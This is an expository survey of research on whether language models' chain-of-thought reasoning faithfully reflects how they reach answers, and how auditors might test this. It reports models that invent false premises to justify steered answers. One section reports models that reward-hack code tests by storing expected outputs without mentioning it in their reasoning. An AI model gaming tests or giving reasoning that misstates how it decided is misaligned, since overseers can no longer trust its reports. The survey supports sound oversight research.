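Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both methods on five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and were not trained to reason at length before answering. Each of the four tasks had two possible answers, and the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers read the activations at that final colon, trained difference-of-means probes on 500 examples per task and tested them on another 500. They also shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter.

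The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models, and their average accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Task | Example | Probe AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Someone at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social norms | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
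| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost, given two clues? | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. It was lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that on this task the models worked out the answer while writing.

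That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes did far better. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time on a two-way choice, and answers close to guesses are hard to predict from any activations. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect weak models rather than late decisions.

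An answer that a probe can read early may still change. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Substituting misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, the task with nearly perfect probes. The models did not need their reasoning to answer these questions, but they often followed the substituted reasoning when it supported a different answer.

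### What steered models write

For the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations along the probe's direction, towards the opposite answer, at every token after the prompt. They compared this with an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers in every combination, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models, which the random push affected less. At high strengths, the random push still changed about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options.

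The reasoning that accompanied the changed answers went wrong in two ways that interest an auditor:

- **Invented premises.** Asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, a model originally answered no. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false.
- **True premises with a conclusion that does not follow.** A model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

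The first kind is more dangerous in an audit because the trace agrees with the answer. A grader pushed towards a high grade might write that an essay cites two surveys when it cites none, and the marks would still add up to that grade.

In a random sample of 200 steered answers, a judge model found both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow in 108. It found invented premises with a valid conclusion in 47 and true premises with an invalid conclusion in 40. The remaining five looked sound. The share with both faults rose with steering strength, so in many of these traces the model was breaking down rather than defending an answer. The judge gave the same label on a second run 81.5% of the time.

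Cox and colleagues argue that when the premises stay true and only the conclusion changes, the model must have reached its answer by a path that bypasses the written reasoning. But they steered the tokens of the final answer as well as those of the reasoning, so the steering may have directly affected which answer the model chose. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

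When they translated the probe's directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, rather than answer labels. They take this to mean that the probe detects a concept that determines the answer in context, and that the model may have no separate representation of "my answer is A". Similarly, an essay probe might detect "good essay" rather than "6", and a grader that represents an essay as good has not necessarily settled on a mark.

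### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much weaker on this model, except on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than the random direction did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on their written reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got stronger results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used probes to predict whether the model would decide to call a tool, such as a search engine. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The probes did worse early in the reasoning but recovered by the end, and their first prediction matched their final one more than 80% of the time.

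Steering then changed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the highest strength, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in logic puzzles, and no decisions changed. This is a better control than a random direction because it shows that a meaningful but unrelated direction doesn't affect the decision.

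The steered models often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered, it still noted that the tool didn't match the request, but it reasoned that the right action must be to set the volume to 100, and did so.

These results weaken the idea that reasoning models in general are hard to steer. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. The failure Cox and colleagues saw may therefore come from the model's architecture. The tasks also differ. The prompt lists the available tools, and for some questions the list is empty, so a probe could predict many decisions just by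 detecting this.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On one benchmark, steering made it call a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning in favor of the new decision may have made the model more likely to choose it, but the researchers steered throughout generation, so a longer response also received more steering.

### When the answer settles

A probe at a single position can't show when a model reaches its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the *logit lens* after every reasoning step in nine open models on seven benchmarks. This method applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, which gives a probability for each possible token. The researchers counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the correct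 answer had appeared in the text so far.

The alignment score is the share of steps at which the two measures agree. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal reading rises above 0.3 at step 3 and stays above it, and the text first gives the answer at step 8. The measures agree on steps 1 and 2, when neither shows the answer, and on steps 8 to 10, when both do, so the score is 50%.

The average across models and benchmarks was 61.9%. It varied more by benchmark than by model, from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a test of broad knowledge. The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping classes:

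| Class | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The text continues while the internal reading barely changes | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The reading jumps, but the text shows no change in its answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The reading and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The two disagree for a while, then agree again | 5.2% |
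| Premature convergence | The reading fixes on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it | 1.4% |

"Confabulated" here describes timing. The content of such a step may be perfectly true, unlike Messi's basketball career.

Li and colleagues interpret the 58.0% as text written after the model has settled on its answer. But their definition requires only that the reading barely change, so a reading that stays low also meets it. They report that 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, and that the alignment score had almost no correlation with how often models committed early. A low alignment score alone is therefore poor evidence that the model chose its answer in advance. Li and colleagues found the lowest alignment where reasoning helped most, which seems to conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding that early probes did worst on the task where reasoning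 helped most. The two findings may be compatible, because low alignment need not mean an early answer.

The method has two other weak points. It tracks the correct answer, so if a model settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, every step counts as aligned. The text check searches for the answer's wording, so a passing mention of the right option counts as reaching it.

Further experiments suggest that many of the confabulated steps were unnecessary. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, though part of that gain could arise if these steps come later, when the model has done more of the reasoning. In another test, removing the answer's direction from the activations changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, but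 that figure comes from only 20 questions and the most effective of four intervention strengths.

Training a model to reason changed the mix of mismatches. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% in the ordinary Qwen2.5 model to 37.4% in the DeepSeek-R1 version built on it, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. An auditor with a monitor set up for the first model would need to look for different signs in the second.

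### Following one criterion through the reasoning

An auditor can also track one consideration that is supposed to affect the answer, rather than the answer itself. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, by a different team (also Li and colleagues), did this with safety. Qwen 3-4B had to decide whether to create playlists that users requested, some of which were hateful or harmful. The researchers inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning and measured how far the later steps moved along their direction for unsafe requests.

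When the flawed step changed the final decision, the shift in activations usually lasted for many steps. When the decision stayed the same, the activations soon returned to their earlier course. The researchers conclude that the model used its reasoning in the first group and mostly ignored it in the second. But the lasting shift is partly a result of how they sorted the cases. They grouped them by whether the decision changed, and a model that will refuse a request probably has different safety activations from one that will accept it. Some groups were also small, and the researchers warn that their direction may partly represent refusal rather than danger.

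### Turning activations into words

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced VERITAS, which classifies a whole reasoning trace as faithful or unfaithful. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, which is related to the logit lens. The Jacobian lens estimates how an activation in one layer affects what the model will later write, and expresses the result as words.

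VERITAS first compares faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, dividing each into five equal parts. For every layer and part, it finds the five words whose directions best match the difference. On one benchmark, the words that most strongly marked faithful traces included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". VERITAS then measures which of these words are active in a new trace, where they are active and how the pattern changes from step to step. Finally, a simple classifier combines the measurements.

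The method's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces) averaged 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B across five datasets. The best alternatives scored 65.5% and 64.4%, respectively. The alternatives included probes on ordinary activations and small language models acting as judges.

However, the activations usually come from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen or Llama as it processed finished traces, many of which came from other models, including closed ones such as GPT-4o-mini. VERITAS can therefore check traces from a closed model, but it can't detect a shortcut that left no sign in the text. The labels also depend largely on the text. In four of the datasets, experts judged whether each trace was faithful, and in the fifth, a trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged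 a misleading hint. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by reading applies to the expert labels, and so to a classifier trained on them.

### Unlearning a step

A model can often still supply a fact after the sentence stating it is deleted from the reasoning, because the knowledge remains in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes the knowledge from the weights.

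The model first answers a question with written reasoning. For each sentence of that reasoning, the researchers take a fresh copy of the model and train it briefly to make the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less probable. They adjust only the parts of the network that earlier work had linked to stored facts, and use other sentences to keep the rest of its behaviour stable. The altered copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the original answer depended on the knowledge in that sentence. A finer measure records the drop in probability:

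s = p(y | original model) − p(y | altered model),

where y is the original answer.

Researchers tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of general-knowledge and science questions. Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text did.

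Training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the sentence, so Tutek and colleagues checked its answers to 20 other questions. Between 0.5% and 5% of those answers changed. A trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so the chance of passing because of unrelated damage grows with the number of sentences. With five sentences and a 3% chance for each, about 14% of traces would pass this way. All the reported rates are higher than that, but the lowest are not much higher.

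When the answer doesn't change after unlearning, the model may have had another way to reach it, or the training may not have removed the knowledge. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer were a poor guide to the effect of unlearning that sentence, with a correlation of only 0.15.

The test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same restriction when it uses the method. The test can show that the reasoning expresses knowledge the answer depends on, but not that writing out the reasoning contributed to the answer.

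Unlearning has a more basic problem in rubric grading, because the model has no stored copy of a fact like "This essay cites two surveys" to remove. It gets that fact from reading the essay in the prompt. An auditor could try to remove general knowledge that the grader relies on, such as that a survey can count as evidence, but this would not test whether the grader used the mark it wrote for a particular essay.

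### Tracing the flow of information

A more direct approach is to measure how much of the answer depends on the trace and how much depends on the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for faithful reasoning. With X for the prompt, M for the trace and Y for the answer, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(Y | M) is low.
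- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(X; Y | M) ≈ 0. This is the condition that two essays with the same marks must get the same grade.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency by having a second model predict the answer from the trace alone. For the other two conditions, one method uses *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens as it writes new ones. The auditor blocks the answer from attending to the prompt and measures how much the answer's probabilities change, then repeats the test with the trace blocked instead. In the essay example, blocking the essay should not change the grade, but blocking the marks should disrupt it.

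Blocking attention doesn't fully isolate the written marks. The model had access to the essay when it processed each mark, so the activations at those tokens can carry information about the essay that the words "true" and "false" do not. A grade could still depend on the essay's length through those activations.

The other method uses gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change at each token would affect the answer. The auditor adds up these sensitivities for the prompt and for the trace, and divides each sum by the total. If the essay in the prompt accounts for 6 units, the marks in the trace for 3 and the answer itself for 1, the essay's share is 60% and the marks' share is 30%. Because each share is based on a sum over tokens, an essay of 800 tokens may outweigh 20 tokens of marks even if each mark has far more influence than any word of the essay. The shares are therefore comparable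 only between records of similar length.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models that had changed their answers after receiving a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters did so in 54.3%, so Qwen should have scored as more faithful. The sufficiency and gradient measures gave that order, but the attention measure of necessity reversed it. Comparing two models is a weak test, because a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The attention measure of completeness also became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer, which is common after training.

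The same idea can guide training. In one of their experiments, Jia and colleagues rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary training, they almost never mentioned the table in their reasoning. When only the reasoning tokens could directly shape the updates to the model, the models still cheated, but the table usually appeared in their reasoning, where a reader could see it.

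### Probing one item of a rubric

Most of these methods look for the final answer or judge the trace as a whole. An auditor who wants to know whether the grader used its evidence mark needs a probe for evidence. Training one requires essays labeled for evidence, ideally in pairs that match in length and style and differ only in whether they support the thesis. Otherwise, the probe may detect general quality instead, which probably correlates with all four items. Testing it on essays with strong evidence and no thesis, or the reverse, would show whether it can distinguish the items.

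A structured trace makes some of this easier because each mark comes at a known place in the record. The auditor can read the activations just before the model writes the evidence mark, and again just before it writes the grade. Researchers who study free text first have to divide it into steps, and software sometimes does this incorrectly.

The auditor can then use steering to distinguish a grader that adds up its marks from one that chooses marks to fit a total. In both tests below, the original record has the marks true, true, false, true and a grade of 6, and the auditor stops steering before the model writes the grade.

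| Test | If the grade comes from the marks | If the marks come from the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards "no evidence" as the model writes item 2 | Item 2 becomes false and the grade falls to 4 | The grade stays at 6, whatever happens to item 2 |
| Push towards a low grade before item 1 | The marks and the grade stay the same | Some marks become false to fit a lower total |

The second test is the rubric version of the Messi example, since to justify a low grade, the model would deny that an essay has a thesis. The test works only if the low-grade direction doesn't also carry information about the individual rubric items. Otherwise, steering along that direction could change the marks of a grader that follows its rubric perfectly.

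Some published work comes close to this. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trained probes to detect open brackets and to identify which arithmetic operation a model was using at each step of a maths problem. The playlist study followed a single policy criterion through a decision. Both studies worked with free-text reasoning rather than a form with named fields.

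The main obstacle for most auditors is access. Probes, steering, and gradient and attention tests all require the model's weights, and unlearning also requires training a new copy for every sentence. The provider of a closed model can run all of these tests, but its customers can't. Customers can replay stored records through an open model, as VERITAS does, but this shows how the open model represents the records, not how the grader produced them.

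## How accurate the tests are when the true process is known

To find out how often any of these tests is right, an auditor needs cases where the true process is known. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such cases are scarce because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning. If an edited mark leaves the essay grade at 6 and the auditor concludes that the grader took a shortcut, there is usually no way to prove the auditor wrong.

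Researchers get labels in several ways. Some give a model a process they have chosen. Others design tasks whose answers show what the model must have done, compare the model's answers with and without a hint, or ask experts to label traces by hand.

### Planting a known process

The planted process closest to a rubric comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each person, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the person chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per person but not the weights.

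The researchers then used logistic regression, as Freedman and Toni did, to estimate each model's weights from its new choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that regression can recover a decision rule, since some of the remaining error probably comes from the models learning the weights imperfectly.

The models' own reports were less accurate. In separate conversations, they stated weights that correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. At 0.54, the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. The untrained models' statements barely correlated with those weights, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

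*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may also have taught the model facts about the preferences, which it could recall without monitoring its decision. That matters less to an auditor who only wants an accurate declaration, but a recalled fact could become outdated if later training changed how the model decides.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, planted facts instead of weights, and used them to test the tests. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, a model that has been given the false fact that she is a researcher should answer no. So should a model that has been given the false fact that she is a lawyer. "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A useful metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Its *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it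 does:

D = (number of pairs where score(faithful) > score(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs).

They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which gives eight results per metric. The table shows the range.

| Metric | What it checks | Lowest | Highest | Results above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.286 | 0.752 | 2 of 8 |
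| Filler | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots affects it | 0.266 | 0.824 | 4 of 8 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether an inserted error affects it | 0.405 | 0.599 | 4 of 8 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives rewording | 0.509 | 0.609 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, on reasoning | Whether the same input words drive the reasoning and the answer | 0.318 | 0.939 | 6 of 8 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0 of 8 |
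| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 of 8 |

The paraphrasing test gave the most consistent results, but only five of the eight were significantly above 0.5, and none was much above 0.6. The filler test scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen but 0.280 on the same task with Gemma, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a test will work on another.

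The scores near zero overstate how badly the metrics do. The last two metrics rate explanations so coarsely that the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Even a metric that labeled explanations "faithful" or "unfaithful" at random would score only 0.25. On fact-checking with Qwen, early answering rose from 0.030 to 0.752 when it used the change in the answer's probability instead of a yes-or-no result, which is a good reason for auditors to use a model's probabilities when they can see them.

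Some of the labels are also doubtful. If the model has learned a planted fact, it should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches the fact than to the other one. This was true for fewer than half of the pairs on the analogy task, so that task's score of 0.939, the highest in the table, may mean little. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations, so the metrics mainly scored text that the tested model had not produced.

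### Tasks whose answers reveal the steps

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva introduced the BonaFide benchmark in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026). It does not plant anything in the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes BonaFide's tasks as ones where the output can reveal which intermediate computations must have occurred. According to Pan and Pan, the labels come from correct answers reached outright and answers that follow a wrong hint.

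The second kind is easier to interpret. Suppose the prompt for an arithmetic problem suggests a wrong answer, 418, and the model gives 418. The model is very unlikely to have calculated that number, so it almost certainly used the hint, and a trace that appears to derive 418 from the problem is unfaithful. In the first kind, a correct answer that is too hard to guess shows that the model did the necessary computation somewhere. This is weaker evidence about the trace, because a model can compute a step internally and also write it down without using the written version.

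*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that metrics that work by altering the reasoning had below-chance AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for probes) against Gur-Arieh and colleagues' labels. These metrics therefore tended to rate faithful traces as more suspicious than unfaithful ones.

A metric that does better than chance can still be too weak for judging individual records. Suppose a metric has an AUROC of 0.70, and its scores for faithful and unfaithful traces follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half of the unfaithful traces would also flag about 23% of the faithful ones. If 100 of 1,000 essay records were unfaithful, the auditor would get 50 correct flags and about 206 false ones. Such a metric might still help compare two large sets of records, if its errors are similar in both.

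### Labels from human experts

*FaithCoT-Bench* instead had two experts label each of over 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. The experts marked over 300 as unfaithful, either because the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance or because its steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

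These labels may not reflect the true process because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a reader can't tell how a model decided by reading its explanation. A skipped step shows that the written argument is incomplete, but the model may have followed exactly that incomplete argument. The experts' final agreement was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but they had already discussed their disagreements, and they discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but those criteria may still fail to identify the true process.

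Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods against these labels. The table shows the average F1 score (0 to 100) for some of the main methods across the 16 combinations of model and subject.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 |
| Model judging each step | 55 |
| Model judging the whole trace | 62 |

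The model judges did best, but they had an advantage because they read the text, as the experts did, and can look for the same signs. The other methods measure how the answer responds to changes, which the experts never saw.

Shen and colleagues also found that the best judge did worse on traces from stronger models, and they suggest that these models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. The judge's average F1 was 74 on Llama's traces and 47 on Gemini's. But F1 also tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful, and random guessing scored 40 on Llama's traces and only 23 on Gemini's. Much of the drop probably comes from Gemini having fewer unfaithful traces.

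### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues re-analysed these labels and found that 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as any metric they tested. A metric can therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it mostly detects wrong answers.

To separate the two, they scored traces with right and wrong answers separately. The table gives the AUROC for each group.

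| Method | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting steps that earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Removing steps, read as its designers intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

None of the metrics did detectably better than chance on wrong answers. The judge still beat chance, but did much worse than on right answers. This is a serious limitation because auditors often investigate a model after it has made a mistake, and they need to know whether it followed its procedure and still made an error or did not follow the procedure.

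The step-removal metric did worse than chance. It deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, treating a large change as a sign of faithfulness. Among traces with correct answers, those that experts called faithful averaged 0.230, while those they called post-hoc averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can easily recover a missing step, while a model justifying an answer it could not otherwise reach depends on every line of its text. The early answering and filler tests may have a similar bias, because they also remove text that a capable model can replace.

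The experts could have been wrong, so the researchers repeated the test with labels that did not depend on human judgement. They collected problems that a model got wrong, added a hint giving the right answer, and kept the traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric was again worse than chance, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This result isn't conclusive, because the genuine traces came from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should have little effect. The metric measures whether the model needs its written steps, and a model can follow a procedure without needing to write it down.

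Both sets of labels are also less stable than they look. When the researchers reran Llama without the hint on the problems in its hinted set, it solved 59% of them, so in many cases the model might have changed its answer without any hint. The expert labels also changed between versions. The benchmark's paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with right answers, but the later public release has 107, even though it contains more labelled traces overall. Using the paper's counts, 52% of unfaithful traces end in a wrong answer, rather than 69%.

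### How the classifier changes the score

Many studies give a model a hint, select the cases where its answer changes to match, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces from 12 open models in three ways:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
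- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three model judges on traces that matched none of them, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The first figure is uncertain because Young's results for each type of hint imply about 82% for the patterns alone. The other two figures are consistent with the detailed results and differ by 12.9 points.

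Most of the disagreement concerned what counts as an acknowledgement. In a typical trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested answer B, works through the problem and says that it also arrives at B. The pattern list counts this as faithful because the hint appears in the text. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the model presents its answer as independent. On hints that appeal to a person's opinion, the second method classified 97.3% of traces as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. There were 883 traces that only the second method called faithful, and two that only Sonnet did.

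The choice also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the second method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young treats both readings as defensible and recommends reporting the range. The stricter reading is usually more useful for auditing a declared procedure. Suppose the essay grader writes, "The teacher's note describes a strong student, but on the rubric alone this essay earns 6." If removing the note lowers the grade to 4, the record mentions the note but misstates its role. None of Young's three classifiers directly checks what role a hint played, because they use only the text. Cases are also selected based on a single hinted answer that differs from the model's original answer, so some of the changes may have happened by chance.

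### How scoring only correct answers changes the result

A score can change depending on which traces are included, even if every trace is classified perfectly. In the earlier example, a grader responded properly to an edit on 60 of the 80 essays it had graded correctly and on 5 of the 20 it had graded incorrectly. Its score was 65% on all 100 essays, but 75% on the correctly graded ones alone.

Pan and Pan's formula for this difference follows from the definition of the two scores. As before, C is 1 when the original answer is correct, and A is 1 when the answer responds properly to the edit. The score on correct cases is E[AC] / P(C = 1), where E means the average over all traces, and the overall score is E[A]. Subtracting gives

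Δ = (E[AC] − E[A] · P(C = 1)) / P(C = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

In the example, E[AC] is 0.60, E[A] is 0.65 and P(C = 1) is 0.80. The covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing it by 0.80 gives 0.10, the 10-point difference. This is algebra, so it holds whatever the cause.

They measured the difference on generated arithmetic problems for four models that did not get everything right.

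| Model | Accuracy | Score, all traces | Score, correct only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. For GLM-5.3, about 43% of the gap was associated with the number of operations in the problem, because the model did better on short problems both before and after the edit. The test design may also contribute to the gap. The model received the original and edited problems separately, so responding properly meant solving a second, similar problem. A model that is good at arithmetic will tend to solve both, whether or not it relies on its written steps.

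Scoring only the cases a model answered correctly can also lower the result. Large Qwen models often answered code questions correctly by working from the function and ignoring an edited trace. If a model responds properly on 40 of 80 correct cases and 15 of 20 wrong ones, scoring only the correct cases gives 50%, but scoring all of them gives 55%. An auditor therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a few points.

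Other selection rules cause similar problems. Tutek and colleagues test only questions that a model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and Young's data contain only answers that changed to match a hint. Pan and Pan describe BonaFide's labels as coming from correct answers and answers that follow a hint. If so, the labels leave out ordinary mistakes, where Angdembay and colleagues found detection hardest.

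### Whether accuracy carries over to a new setting

A test that works on one model or subject may fail on another. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of detector on 14,996 traces, covering four kinds of reasoning and eight model families. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when applied to a different subject, model or language. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, below chance, when the language changed. Detectors moved from open models to closed ones scored between 0.52 and 0.60, so a test that an auditor calibrates on an open model may do little better than chance on a commercial grader.

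Over 80% of the inconsistency in the verdicts came from random variation between runs, although the researchers had expected changes of setting to explain most of it. Their own detector, SIFT, was more consistent than a single run of any other detector, but it gave no verdict on 51% of traces, and combining four runs of an ordinary detector nearly matched its consistency. Repeating a test several times is therefore an easy way to make its verdicts more consistent, though it can't correct a detector that is consistently wrong about a new model.

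How researchers produce unfaithful examples also affects whether a detector will work elsewhere. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models the right answer and instructed them to write convincing reasoning for it. These traces were the easiest to make and detect, and probes could tell them from genuine ones in all seven models. But such probes did no better than chance on the expert-labelled traces. Probes trained on the unmentioned hints did slightly better. Their average AUROC on wrong answers was 0.616 in Llama, significantly above chance, but 0.484 in Qwen.

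Success on one metric also doesn't guarantee success on another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained three models to score better on one of six metrics at a time. Training on metrics based on unlearning consistently improved scores on the others, but training on a text-editing metric did not always improve scores on the other text-editing metrics. Sun, who worked on the study, concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

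### From special tasks to rubrics, policies and checklists

Sun also warns that labels from constructed tasks are specific to those tasks. Rubrics differ from these tasks in ways that sometimes help the auditor, because the rubric determines the new grade after an edit to the essay record, and the auditor can score the response without a faithfulness label. This removes much of the uncertainty that comes with prose edits, so the near-chance results for prose metrics shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how well a rubric edit works.

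Other differences make the auditor's job harder. A hint is a single piece of text that researchers can add or remove, but a grader's shortcut may combine length, vocabulary and general polish, so a detector that finds unmentioned hints may miss it. Essays also rarely have one correct grade, so an auditor may be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones the way Angdembay and colleagues did. Policies are even harder to audit when their terms need interpretation, because the auditor may not know what following the policy would have produced.

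Some rubric tests are designed to have a known right answer. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbers on a rubric's levels while keeping their descriptions. If 5 meant excellent and 1 poor, 1 now means excellent. A judge that follows the descriptions should give equivalent scores once the numbers are converted back. A drop in agreement of more than 0.02 beyond the judge's normal variation counted as a violation. The paper found that current judges are sensitive to the numbering, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks. This shows that something other than the descriptions affected the scores, but it doesn't show what a judge does when the numbers run in the usual order.

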